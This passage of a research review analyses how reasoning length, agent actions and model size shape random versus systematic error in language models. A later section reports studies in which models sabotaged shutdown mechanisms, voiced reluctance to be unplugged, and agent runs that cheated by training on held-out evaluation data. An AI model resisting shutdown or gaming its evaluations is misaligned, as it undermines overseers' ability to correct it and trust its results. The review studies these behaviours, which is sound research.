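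More reasoning can also strengthen a mistake. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examined how OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasons about factual questions. With more reasoning, wrong answers appeared earlier and recurred more often, often supported by invented details. In one example, the model began uncertain and grew confident in a wrong answer. If every attempt settled on the same false answer, the added error would be systematic. The paper did not measure whether attempts agreed, so its results show only that longer reasoning does not always leave a model undecided.

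### Forcing a model to continue

A stronger intervention prevents the model from stopping. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) replaced the marker that ends a model's reasoning with "Wait" and let the model continue. They repeated this several times and sampled a set of answers after each addition. They measured spread mainly on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

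On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, lengthening the reasoning from 385 to 6,136 tokens raised the entropy of the answers from 0.23 to 2.79. Accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent at about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at about 16,000. On MATH-500, which is harder, entropy first rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved slightly. At about 16,000 tokens, entropy reached 3.0 and accuracy was 78.3 percent, compared with 83.2 percent when the model was not forced to reason longer.

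Entropies this high cannot come from the final answers alone. If 78 percent of the answers are correct, an average entropy of 3.0 would require the wrong ones to spread over more than a thousand different values per problem. The measure probably also includes differences in how the model words its answer. Forced reasoning clearly made this model's output less predictable, but the twelvefold increase in entropy on GSM8K does not show that disagreement about the answer also rose twelvefold.

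Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall in accuracy with a simple model. Answers are points on a line, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ², and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve, with variance s², around the correct one. If d is the distance between the two centers, the expected reward is

1/√(2π(s² + σ²)) × exp(−d² / (2(s² + σ²)))

The reward is highest when s² + σ² = d². With d = 3 and s = 1, it rises until the variance of the answers, σ², reaches 8, and then falls. When d is smaller than s, any increase in variance lowers the reward. More spread helps when the usual answer is wrong, because some answers are then right by luck, and it hurts when the usual answer is right. The same holds for multiple-choice answers, even though they do not lie on a line. Scattering answers evenly over four options raises accuracy from 0 to 25 percent if the model was always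 wrong, and lowers it from 100 to 25 percent if the model was always right. A change in accuracy therefore does not measure a change in spread.

Ghosal and colleagues also measured a different kind of spread from the one in the median split. They fixed one chain of reasoning and sampled several answers from its end, whereas Hägele and colleagues took one answer from each of many separate chains. For the Brier variance, the two are related by

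variance over all attempts = average variance of answers from the same chain + variance between the chains' average answers

The first term can shrink while the total grows if each chain reliably leads to one answer but different chains lead to different answers. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) reports a decrease in the first term, based on answers sampled at successive points along a single chain on problems the model could solve. At first the model could not find the correct answer, then it gave it some of the time, and by the end it gave it every time. This fits the entropy of only 0.02 that Ghosal and colleagues measured on MATH-500 before they forced the model to continue. A chain tends to settle on an answer by its natural end, and forcing it past that point can make the answer vary again.

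If finished chains are this settled, most of the random error in ordinary attempts must come from differences between chains. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) takes a similar view, that the useful variation between attempts comes from which chain the model happens to write. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) supports this with an experiment that cut off chains partway, had the model write the rest again, and checked whether it reached the same answer. Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The same design could test the effect of length by keeping the question and the first part of the reasoning fixed and changing only how much the model writes afterwards.

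### Answers that change along a chain

Several more studies test whether models reach a correct answer but then keep reasoning and switch to a wrong one, which researchers call overthinking. These studies measure accuracy at different points in a chain of reasoning, so they give only indirect evidence about random error.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, forced two 32-billion-parameter models to stop at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, adding "Wait" when a model tried to finish early. On GPQA-Diamond, the better model's accuracy rose from 41.4 percent at 2,000 tokens to 55.6 percent at 10,000, then fell to 53.1 percent at 16,000. They also counted how often answers to 60 competition problems changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. These counts cannot be correct as described, because from 1,000 tokens onward the paper lists 142 changes to a right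 answer and 31 to a wrong one, a net gain of 111 correct answers on 60 problems.

To check whether forcing caused the decline, Zhou and colleagues compared forced reasoning with 312 cases in which the model naturally wrote more than 8,000 tokens. Accuracy between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens was similar, at 47.3 percent for natural reasoning and 48.2 percent for forced. But models naturally write more on harder problems, so the natural decline may reflect difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0, which removes the random draw, so the experiment contains no variation between attempts.

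In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 16 different reasoning chains per question from six models, cut each chain at many points, and sampled 16 answers at each cut. Accuracy at the end of a chain was 9.03 points below its peak within the chain when averaged over all benchmarks, and 16.98 points below on GPQA-Diamond. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, but among those that changed it, losses became more common relative to gains.

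The loss is probably exaggerated because it is measured from the best of many noisy estimates. If answers are right half the time at every one of 30 cuts, the best of the 30 estimates will typically be near 75 percent by luck alone, which looks like a loss of 25 points. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) notes a similar problem and includes a prediction, recorded before the test, that more checkpoints would reveal more cases of overthinking, since each is another chance to catch a briefly correct answer. An earlier recount with fewer checkpoints had found fewer cases.

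Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, also forced an answer after every step, mainly with models that reason about images. The models reached the correct answer at some point but finished with a wrong one on 11 percent of multiple-choice questions and 24 percent of open-ended questions. Caldarella and colleagues argue that random fluctuation is not the main cause, because lucky guesses should be more common with a fixed list of options. The argument is reasonable, although open-ended questions may also be harder in other ways.

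*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* also shows how easily natural length can mislead. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among chains still running fell by 20.2 points in one set of results and 23.7 points in another. Chains on easy problems finish first, so the remaining chains are increasingly on difficult problems, and their accuracy would fall even if additional reasoning did no harm.

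### What this says about cause

Length cannot have one fixed effect on random error. Naturally long attempts contain more random error, larger budgets slightly reduce it in most of the models tested, and forcing a small model to continue past its usual stopping point makes its output more varied. The simplest explanation is that the median split mostly selects attempts that have gone off course, which are both longer and less predictable. If so, a long attempt is a sign that its answer may be unreliable, but cutting it short would not necessarily make the answer more reliable. The budget results support this explanation only weakly, because budgets change length so little. The "Wait" experiments make models reason past the point where they would have stopped, which is not how ordinary long attempts arise.

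A better test would interrupt all 30 attempts at a question after the same number of tokens, collect an answer from each, and repeat this at several lengths. Every attempt would then contribute to every length, even those that would have been short. If the answers varied more at later cutoffs, reasoning itself would be adding random error. If they varied less while the naturally long attempts still disagreed, length would accompany random error without causing it. Guan and colleagues have already collected such answers on GPQA-Diamond, but they analyzed how often the answers were correct, not how much they differed between chains.

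## Coding agents that take more actions

For a coding agent, length can mean the number of actions as well as the number of tokens. An action might open a file, search the code or run a program, and the model reads the result before it chooses the next action. Hägele and colleagues tested whether the random share of error also rises with the number of actions. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from the code-sharing site GitHub.

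Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini attempted every issue 30 times, for 15,000 runs per model. Each model repeatedly reasoned, issued a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) and read the output, with no specialized tools. A run could last at most 250 messages and one hour.

### Scoring a repair test by test

Every issue comes with a list of unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of the software's behavior. Some of these tests fail before the repair and should pass after it. The rest already pass, and they check that the repair has not broken anything else. Hägele and colleagues recorded each run as a list of ones and zeros, with 1 for a passed test, and compared it with a list of all ones. If y is the result of one test in one run, and m is the share of runs in which that test passes, then for each issue

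average over runs and tests of (1 − y)² = average over tests of (1 − m)² + average over runs and tests of (y − m)²

total error = bias² + variance

This is the same Brier split as before, with tests in place of answer options. Each test result is 0 or 1, so the total error is the fraction of tests that fail.

For a single test, error-incoherence takes a very simple form. Suppose the test passes with probability p. The error is 1 − p and the squared bias is (1 − p)², so the variance is the difference between them, p(1 − p). The random share is therefore

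p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p

The random share of the error on one test is the test's pass rate. Over many tests, it is the average pass rate weighted by failures, so a test that fails twice as often counts twice as much. For a single issue, if we pick one failed test result at random, the random share is the chance that the same test passes in another randomly chosen run.

The table works this out for an invented issue with four tests.

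| Test | Pass rate | Error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.0625 |

The random share is 0.0625 divided by 0.375, or 0.17. This is far below the average pass rate of 0.625 because the test that never passes accounts for two thirds of the failures.

A list of passes and failures does not record how a test failed. If an agent never passes a test, the measure therefore counts all of the agent's error on that test as systematic, even if it makes a different mistake in every run. On a multiple-choice question, scattered wrong answers would count partly as random.

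For the same reason, the random share cannot exceed the average pass rate. The average variance is the average of p minus the average of p², and the average of p² is at least the square of the average of p. If the average pass rate is 10 percent, at most 10 percent of the error can be random.

The result also depends on whether one scores single tests or whole issues. Suppose an issue has 100 tests, one of which checks the repair. In 29 of 30 runs, the agent fails to fix the fault but breaks nothing. In the remaining run, it leaves a syntax error that makes all 100 tests fail. If one scores the whole issue as solved or unsolved, the agent's error is entirely systematic, because it never solves the issue. Scoring each test separately gives an error-incoherence of 0.74, because the one broken run adds 99 failures on tests that pass in the other 29 runs.

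### Results by model

Hägele and colleagues sorted the issues by the average number of actions a model took on them and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence rose with the number of actions. It started lowest and rose most steeply for o3-mini, and it started higher and rose more slowly for o4-mini. The trends looked similar when they measured length in output tokens or reasoning tokens instead.

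The fraction of failed tests also rose with length. On each test, the random share equals the pass rate, so it would have fallen if every test had only become less likely to pass. It rose because a larger part of the failures came from tests the agent sometimes passes. For example, suppose 90 of 100 tests always pass and 10 never do in a group of short issues. In a group of long issues, 60 always pass and 40 pass half the time. The failure rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent, and the random share goes from 0 to 0.5.

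Part of the steep rise for o3-mini could come from more frequent success. Its score, the proportion of issues on which every test passes, goes up with the number of actions. Hägele and colleagues note that the model performs badly overall and seems to do better when it engages more with a task. If it stops after a few actions on some issues and leaves the software unchanged, the same tests fail every time. On issues where it keeps working, it sometimes succeeds, which raises the random share.

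Because of how the testing software works, Sonnet 4 reasoned only in the first interaction of each run. Its curve is therefore weak evidence about agents that reason before every action, and its reasoning length on SWE-bench covers only that first interaction.

Hägele and colleagues scored runs that reached the limit of 250 messages or one hour as if the agent had changed nothing, which could also affect the results for the longest group. Tests that passed at the start counted as passes, and tests for the repair counted as failures. If all 30 runs on an issue reach the limit, the error is purely systematic. If half reach it and the other half succeed, half of the error on the repair tests is random. The limit could therefore raise or lower the ratio.

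### Shorter and longer runs on the same issue

Hägele and colleagues also applied the median split from the GPQA experiment to the agents, dividing the 30 runs on each issue by number of actions. The two halves had nearly equal scores, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more actions.

The scores are for whole issues, while error-incoherence uses single tests, so the shorter and longer runs could still differ somewhat in how many tests they fail. If they fail tests at the same rate, the failures must be distributed differently. For example, with two tests and a failure rate of one half, the shorter runs might always pass the first test and fail the second, which gives a random share of 0. The longer runs might pass each test half the time, which gives a random share of 0.5.

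In software repair, the longer half may have more random error because the agent edits more files, an explanation that has no counterpart in multiple-choice questions. An agent that changes very little leaves the test results as they were, so they are the same in every run. An agent that edits many files has more chances to break something that worked, and may break different things in different runs. This could happen even if the agent understood the issue equally consistently in both halves. If this explanation is right, most of the extra random error should be on tests that passed before the agent started, which one could check by analyzing them separately from the tests that failed.

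As on GPQA, the split also cannot tell whether additional actions cause random error or follow from an earlier mistake.

### Failure on longer tasks

Several other studies vary the length of a task, but most measure only how often models fail. The most controlled is *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure must come from carrying out the steps.

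Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3 32B answering without reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. Larger models went more turns without a mistake.

If each step succeeds independently with probability q and one error ruins the task, the chance of completing t steps is qᵗ. This chance falls to one half after ln(0.5) ÷ ln(q) steps, which is about 69 steps for a model that gets 99 percent of steps right and 693 for one that gets 99.9 percent right.

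The models did worse than this formula predicts, because their accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect when the history was correct, but they also became less accurate when it contained errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect.

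Models that reason could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. In the 2025 comparison, GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80 percent accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432. Without written reasoning, even the large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six.

These failure rates do not determine the random share, but another result gives a hint about it. When Sinha and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B answer each turn several times and kept the most common answer, its performance improved only slightly. If the model usually gets a step right, voting should remove most accidental slips, so many of the errors were probably ones the model tended to repeat given the same history.

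Under the simple formula, pass-or-fail scoring can also make random error on long tasks look systematic. Suppose every task is equally hard, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time and a single slip causes failure. The random share equals the pass rate, which is 90 percent after 10 steps, 37 percent after 100 and 5 percent after 300. Every failure in this example starts with a chance slip, yet at 300 steps 95 percent of the error counts as systematic. Independent slips would therefore not, by themselves, produce the rise in the random share that Hägele and colleagues found.

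Real agents can have success rates this low. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) tested agents at four task lengths, with three runs at each. On tasks where the agent acts in a physical setting, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 0.926 at the shortest length to 0.407, 0.259 and finally 0.074. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 0.963 to 0.037. GPT-5-mini's three runs varied most at the intermediate lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.231 at the third length compared with 0.064 at the first and last. At the longest length, no more than 7.4 percent of GPT-5-mini's error could count as random under pass-or-fail scoring. On SWE-bench, this limit is much higher if each test is scored separately, because tests that already pass at the start keep the average pass rate up.

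Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, come closer to the question by repeating runs on tasks of different lengths. They wrote 396 tasks in four groups, based on how long each takes a person, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two agent programs. In the standard program, the average success rate was 76.3 percent on the shortest tasks, 59.8 and 50.5 percent on the next two groups, and 52.1 percent on the longest.

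Khanal and colleagues also report a "variance amplification factor", which compares how much success varies across tasks in the two longer groups with how much it varies across tasks in the two shorter groups. This factor doesn't measure random error, because a model that always solves some tasks and never solves others would have high variance even though repeating a task would never change the result.

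The success rates alone nearly determine the amplification factor. For Qwen3 32B, the success rate p falls from 72.7 to 48.8 percent, so p(1 − p) grows by a factor of 1.26, the same figure the paper reports. For MiniMax M2.5, the same calculation gives 2.4, compared with a reported 2.60. High amplification mostly reflects a success rate that starts near 100 percent and moves closer to 50, so the study is evidence about failure rates. Khanal and colleagues conclude instead that high amplification is a sign of capability.

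The results suggest that the number of actions matters more than the time a person would need. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for partial completion, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while scores on document-processing tasks fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight actions, compared with 15 to 25 for software tasks that take a person equally long.

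### Running the same task many times

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest repeated-run study on the same benchmark. The study ran each combination of three open-weight models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The proportion of issues solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst run of the same combination. Results still varied at temperature 0, which should remove the random draw of tokens, because small numerical differences in the computation remain.

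Two runs on the same issue usually began to differ within the first 1 percent of their text. In one pair of runs by Qwen3 32B at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical. One run then searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The other searched a whole directory and solved the issue. Bjarnason and colleagues expect such differences to have larger effects in longer runs, but they did not measure how variation changes with length. Early divergence alone cannot explain a difference in variation between short and long runs, since both diverge almost at once.

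Bjarnason and colleagues measured plain inconsistency, but their figures also allow an estimate of the random share when a whole issue counts as solved or unsolved. For two of the agents, they give the chance that at least one of five runs solves an issue and the chance that all five do. If one run succeeds with probability p, and v = p(1 − p) is the variance, the difference between these chances is

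1 − (1 − p)⁵ − p⁵ = 5v(1 − v)

Since v is never more than 1/4, the average variance is between the average difference divided by 5 and the average difference divided by 3.75. Dividing both bounds by the failure rate gives a range for the random share.

*SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of a GPT-4 agent on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. A single run solved 17.94 percent of the issues on average, and at least one of two runs solved 23.89 percent. The difference between these figures is the variance between runs on the same issue, averaged over all issues.

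| Agent | Issues solved per run | Random share of error, whole issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with SWE-agent | 17.9% | 0.07 |
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 0.15 to 0.20 |

By this stricter standard, at least 80 percent of each agent's error is systematic, so an agent that fails to solve an issue will usually fail on it again. This is evidence against the general claim that coding agents fail mostly at random. The random share could still rise with the number of actions, and these values are not comparable with those of Hägele and colleagues, who scored single tests.

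The same figures show that inconsistency and the random share are different measures. Devstral-2 is the more consistent of the two newer agents, with a gap of 27.1 points between "at least one of five" and "all five", compared with 37.4 for DeepSWE. But the random share of Devstral-2's error is about the same or higher, because it has fewer failures in total.

Agents can also fail repeatedly without doing the same thing each time. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs by models from 11 families and measured how closely each run followed the sequence of tools that successful runs tend to use. This varied least on tasks that a model always solved and most on tasks that it solved only sometimes. The paper interprets tasks that a model always failed as cases where it consistently takes a wrong path, but runs on those tasks still varied more than runs on tasks it always solved.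 Pass-or-fail scoring counts all of these repeated failures as systematic.

Mixed results are common when an agent can do most of the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same GLM-5.1 agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. These counts don't determine the random share. Over the five runs, it would be 0.61 if the agent failed each mixed case once, and 0.19 if it failed each of them four times.

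Low variation can also mean that an agent never succeeds. *SWE-NFI* (2026) tested agents on improvements that leave a program's functions unchanged, and one agent built on GPT-4.1 had an overall improvement score of 0.0 in all five repetitions. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which uses business software, one model scored 0.10 in all three runs of an expense-reimbursement task. Another model's score on a single task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs, even though the software started in the same state each time. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common repeated failure or inconsistency is.

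*EvoWeb* (2026) had agents carry out ten successive requests on web applications, with up to 20 turns per request, and repeated the whole evaluation three times for the Anthropic and OpenAI models. Across the three runs, the standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6. Three runs give only a rough estimate of this variation, and the overall grade can stay stable while results on individual tasks change, because gains and losses cancel out.

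*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) used far more repetitions on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Three agent programs each ran 52 times with each of two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a delayed flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148, and the six combinations of agent program and model averaged between 0.7361 and 0.7456. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, which is larger than the difference between the best and worst averages.

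This task has no correct final score, so the random share depends on the chosen target. For the combination with the highest average, the random share is about 0.002 if the target is a perfect score of 1, and 0.21 if the target is 0.7695, the best score that any run achieved within the rules. SWE-bench does not have this problem because passing every test is a natural target.

The runs also differed in whether they followed the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that ten of the 312 runs either trained on data reserved for evaluation or used information from the batch of flights they were scoring. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. No combination broke the rules in more than five of its 52 runs, so each one followed them in at least 90% of its runs under identical instructions.

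## Questions about shutdown, values and self-preservation

A model's reply about how it feels about being switched off can't be checked against a known fact, whereas GPQA has an answer key and SWE-bench has a list of tests. Developers may still prefer one reply to another. Hägele and colleagues used questions like this to test whether the random share of error also rises with reasoning length when an error means an undesirable answer, such as objecting to shutdown.

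The questions come from Model-Written Evals, a collection of questionnaires from Anthropic about what models say they want and how they say they would act. Despite the name, people wrote about a third of the part on advanced AI risk, and Hägele and colleagues used only the human-written questions because they expected them to be better. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) had already tested models on 15 sets of these questions, with 300 to 1,000 questions per set. The sets cover topics such as seeking power, accepting new goals and cooperating with other AIs. In one question about survival, the user has built a better assistant and plans to unplug the model. The model has to choose whether it is okay with that or not, and being okay with it counts as the safe answer.

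### Fixed options and open answers

In the multiple-choice format, each model answered every question 30 times, reasoning before it picked an option. Hägele and colleagues measured error against the option labelled as safe. With only two options, the Brier split works as it does for a single software test, so the random share equals p, the probability that the model gives the safe answer. For example, a model that objects to being unplugged in one attempt out of ten has a random share of 0.9. Hägele and colleagues plotted the KL version, which is more extreme. It is close to 1 when the safe answer is clearly more common, and about p ÷ (1 − p) when the safe answer is clearly less common.

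For the open format, the researchers removed the options and let the models answer in their own words. An OpenAI embedding model then converted each answer, without the reasoning before it, into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The spread is the average squared distance of the 30 vectors from their average, like the variance in the Brier split. Without a correct answer, however, there is no total error to divide it by. A larger spread therefore means that the answers differ more, which is a weaker finding than a larger random share of error.

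The spread also mixes differences in opinion with differences in wording. Suppose all vectors have length 1. If a model gives each of two fixed replies half the time, and the replies' vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction), the spread is 0.20. If the model instead states the same position 30 times in different words, with a similarity of 0.8 between any two answers, the spread is 0.19. Graham and colleagues grouped 20 answers to a question by the distance between vectors and got 6.3 groups on average. A language model that grouped the same answers by whether they contradicted each other found 1.5. Their study used a different embedding model and different questions, and the number of groups depends on the distance cutoff, but much of the spread in open answers is probably harmless variation.

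### Results by reasoning length

On the multiple-choice questions about survival, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini had higher error-incoherence on questions where they reasoned longer. Results for the other question sets varied more and were sometimes noisier, but Hägele and colleagues report the same upward trend across the sets in their overview.

They left question sets without noticeable trends out of that overview, so it can't show how common the trend is. The omission alone shouldn't make all the trends shown point upward, because a clear downward trend would also be noticeable. Still, a reader who sees only rising curves will get too strong an impression of the trend. The survival questions, which Hägele and colleagues show in the main text, are also unusual. Gema and colleagues had earlier singled them out for their clear trends, while most of the other sets gave flat or noisy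 results.

The results for the open format are more complete because Hägele and colleagues plotted every question set. With few exceptions, the spread of the answers rose with reasoning length. They fitted the trend lines to the logarithms of length and spread, which gives great weight to questions with very small spreads. On this scale, the step from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as the step from 0.01 to 0.1. Points below 0.0001 are missing from the plots but still affect the lines. A few simple questions that a model answers briefly and almost identically every time could therefore make the line much steeper.

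The paper also includes answers from Sonnet 4 to a question about being disconnected. The model switches between the two options on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues state that they chose this example because its variance is among the highest in the dataset, so it shows how inconsistent the model can be on a single question but doesn't show how it usually behaves.

All of these results compare different questions, so the trend on safety questions could come entirely from the kind of question that makes a model reason for longer. Hägele and colleagues report the median split, which compares longer and shorter attempts at the same question, only for GPQA and SWE-bench.

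Gema and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning on the same questions by changing the reasoning budget. On the survival questions, Sonnet 4's share of safe answers fell from 60 to 47 percent as it reasoned more, while o3's rose from 72 to 76 percent and DeepSeek R1's stayed at 71 to 72 percent. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With the largest budget, it often expressed reluctance to be shut down, along with doubt about whether this preference was real.

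Like accuracy on GPQA, these averages don't measure how much the answers vary between attempts. Sonnet 4 gave fewer safe answers when it reasoned more, so more reasoning can change what a model tends to say, but its answers could have become either more or less consistent.

### Ambiguity and indifference

Graham and colleagues identify two reasons a model with stable views can still give conflicting answers. The question may be ambiguous, so the model may interpret it in different reasonable ways on different attempts. Or the model may be indifferent between the options, so when it has to pick one, its choice depends on small random differences in sampling.

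Whether a model resists shutdown can depend heavily on how clear its instructions are. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended partly on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in an environment where others had reported such resistance. The model's reasoning suggested that it treated finishing the task as its main goal, and the resistance vanished when the prompt stated that allowing shutdown had priority.

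A commenter under *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* instead thinks the model recognizes that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goals, but doesn't consider that reason strong enough to override an explicit instruction. Both explanations predict that a clear instruction ends the resistance, so this result doesn't show which is right. The dispute matters less for measuring consistency, because under either explanation a vague prompt leaves more room for variation between attempts.

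As an example of indifference, Graham and colleagues cite research in which models were asked to choose which country's citizens to save. The choices seemed to reveal preferences between nations, but when Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

The survival question about being unplugged has no neutral option. In an example from Gema and colleagues, Sonnet 4 expressed uncertainty about whether it had genuine feelings about termination, described "a subtle reluctance", and chose the answer that it was not okay with being unplugged. A model this unsure could easily choose the other option on the next attempt without having changed its view.

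*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (2024) also provides direct evidence that some of these questions are poorly written. Its audit of the whole collection on advanced AI risk, about 24,500 questions, found missing questions and answer options, irrelevant complications and wrong answer keys. Hägele and colleagues had chosen the human-written questions for their quality, but GPT-4o-mini gave those questions an average quality score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. The scores are only a rough guide to ambiguity because the scoring rules also favored questions that reveal a model's preferences through its choices over questions that ask about them directly.

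A wrong answer key tends to add systematic error, while a missing option or a confusing question is more likely to add random error. A confusing question may also make the model reason for longer, because it has more readings to consider. Ambiguity could therefore make the random share rise with reasoning length even if the reasoning itself didn't make answers less consistent. Two evenly matched options could have the same effect.

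The open format partly tests whether indifference explains the trend, because a model can consistently answer that a question is unclear or that it has no preference. The spread still rose with length in that format. This suggests that indifference isn't the whole explanation, but the evidence is weak because the spread also includes differences in wording. A better test would add a neutral option to the multiple-choice questions, repeat the 30 attempts and measure how much of the trend remains.

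### Questions chosen to exclude both

Graham and colleagues approached the problem by writing 175 new open questions in six categories. They tried to make each question short and clear enough to be read only one way, and chose subjects with high stakes or an obviously preferable answer so that indifference would be unlikely.

| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes advice | 35 | Whether to drive home after four beers |
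| Clear-cut values | 30 | Whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet |
| AI safety | 30 | Whether the model would copy itself beyond its developers' control |
| Situational awareness | 27 | Which tools the model has at the moment |
| Delusion and sycophancy | 27 | Whether the user has a gift for healing by touch |
| Introspection | 26 | Whether the model has goals its developers did not intend |

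Each model answered each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then read all 20 answers together and sorted them into groups. Two answers belong in different groups if no one could sincerely hold both. A refusal counts as a position, so a model that always refuses is scored as fully consistent. The score is the entropy of the groups in nats (calculated with natural logarithms). It is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible, 0.20 if one answer contradicts the other 19, and 0.69 if the answers split evenly between two positions.

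The 16 frontier models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, averaged 0.06 nats. A model would get about this score if one of its 20 answers differed from the rest on three questions out of ten, and all 20 agreed on the other seven. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71 to 94 percent of the questions. The 16 included Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which Hägele and colleagues also tested, so the low scores are not only due to newer models.

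Models with narrow additional training were less consistent. Graham and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 trained further on, for example, insecure code or ways of cheating on tasks. These versions averaged 0.10 to 0.85 nats more than the frontier models. The version trained on insecure code averaged 0.89 nats, a wider spread than an even split between two positions. When asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time.

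The contrast shows that the method can detect contradictions when they are common. In direct tests, the judge also correctly sorted 87 artificial sets of answers, including sets where only one answer in 20 differed. A much smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the judge in 92 percent of cases on whether a set contained more than one position.

In a smaller experiment, Graham and colleagues asked 20 questions, mostly factual, in three versions each, for example one neutral, one offering a tip and one making a threat. Frontier models again rarely contradicted themselves. When answers did vary noticeably, they varied mostly within the same version, so the variation came mainly from sampling rather than from differences between the versions.

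Graham and colleagues conclude that some of the inconsistency reported for frontier models may be due to ambiguity or indifference. That is plausible, but the questions they used may also have favored these models. They chose the questions themselves, had no independent test of whether a question was free of ambiguity and indifference, and acknowledge that their idea of a clear-cut question overlaps with what developers train models to answer. Any commercial chatbot has probably learned to advise against driving after four beers, so its consistency on that question may be weak evidence of how it would answer a question its training did not cover.

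A model's answers can also have low entropy when a high share of its error is random. If a model gives the safe answer on 19 of 20 attempts, its entropy is only 0.20 nats, but its error-incoherence is 0.95 under the Brier split. Rare contradictions will often not appear in 20 attempts.

Graham and colleagues also re-analyzed the original study's multiple-choice data, but their 175 questions do not test whether inconsistency grows with reasoning length. They ran Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini at low reasoning effort, switched reasoning off for the other models that have it, and did not compare different lengths. The low scores therefore measure only how inconsistent these models are when they reason little or not at all. The models might contradict themselves more often after long reasoning.

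They came closest to testing the effect of reasoning when they rewrote the training examples for three of the narrowly trained models so that the answers contained more reasoning. Entropy fell by 0.16 to 0.33 nats, whereas it would be expected to rise if more reasoning always made answers less consistent. But the new examples changed what the models learned as well as how much they wrote. Two of the three models also recovered much of the mathematical ability they had lost in the original training, which could itself have made their answers more consistent.

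## Larger models on easy and hard tasks

Larger models make fewer errors. Hägele and colleagues found that whether the remaining errors are more systematic or more random than those of smaller models depends on how hard the task is.

### How the random share can rise while error falls

A larger model usually has less bias and less variance than a smaller one. The random share still rises if squared bias shrinks by a larger factor than variance. Suppose squared bias falls from 0.40 in a small model to 0.10 in a large one, while variance falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The total error drops from 0.60 to 0.22, but the random share rises from 0.33 to 0.55.

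The error of language models often falls as a power of their size, N. If squared bias is proportional to N^(−a) and variance is proportional to N^(−c), then

variance ÷ bias² is proportional to N^(a − c)

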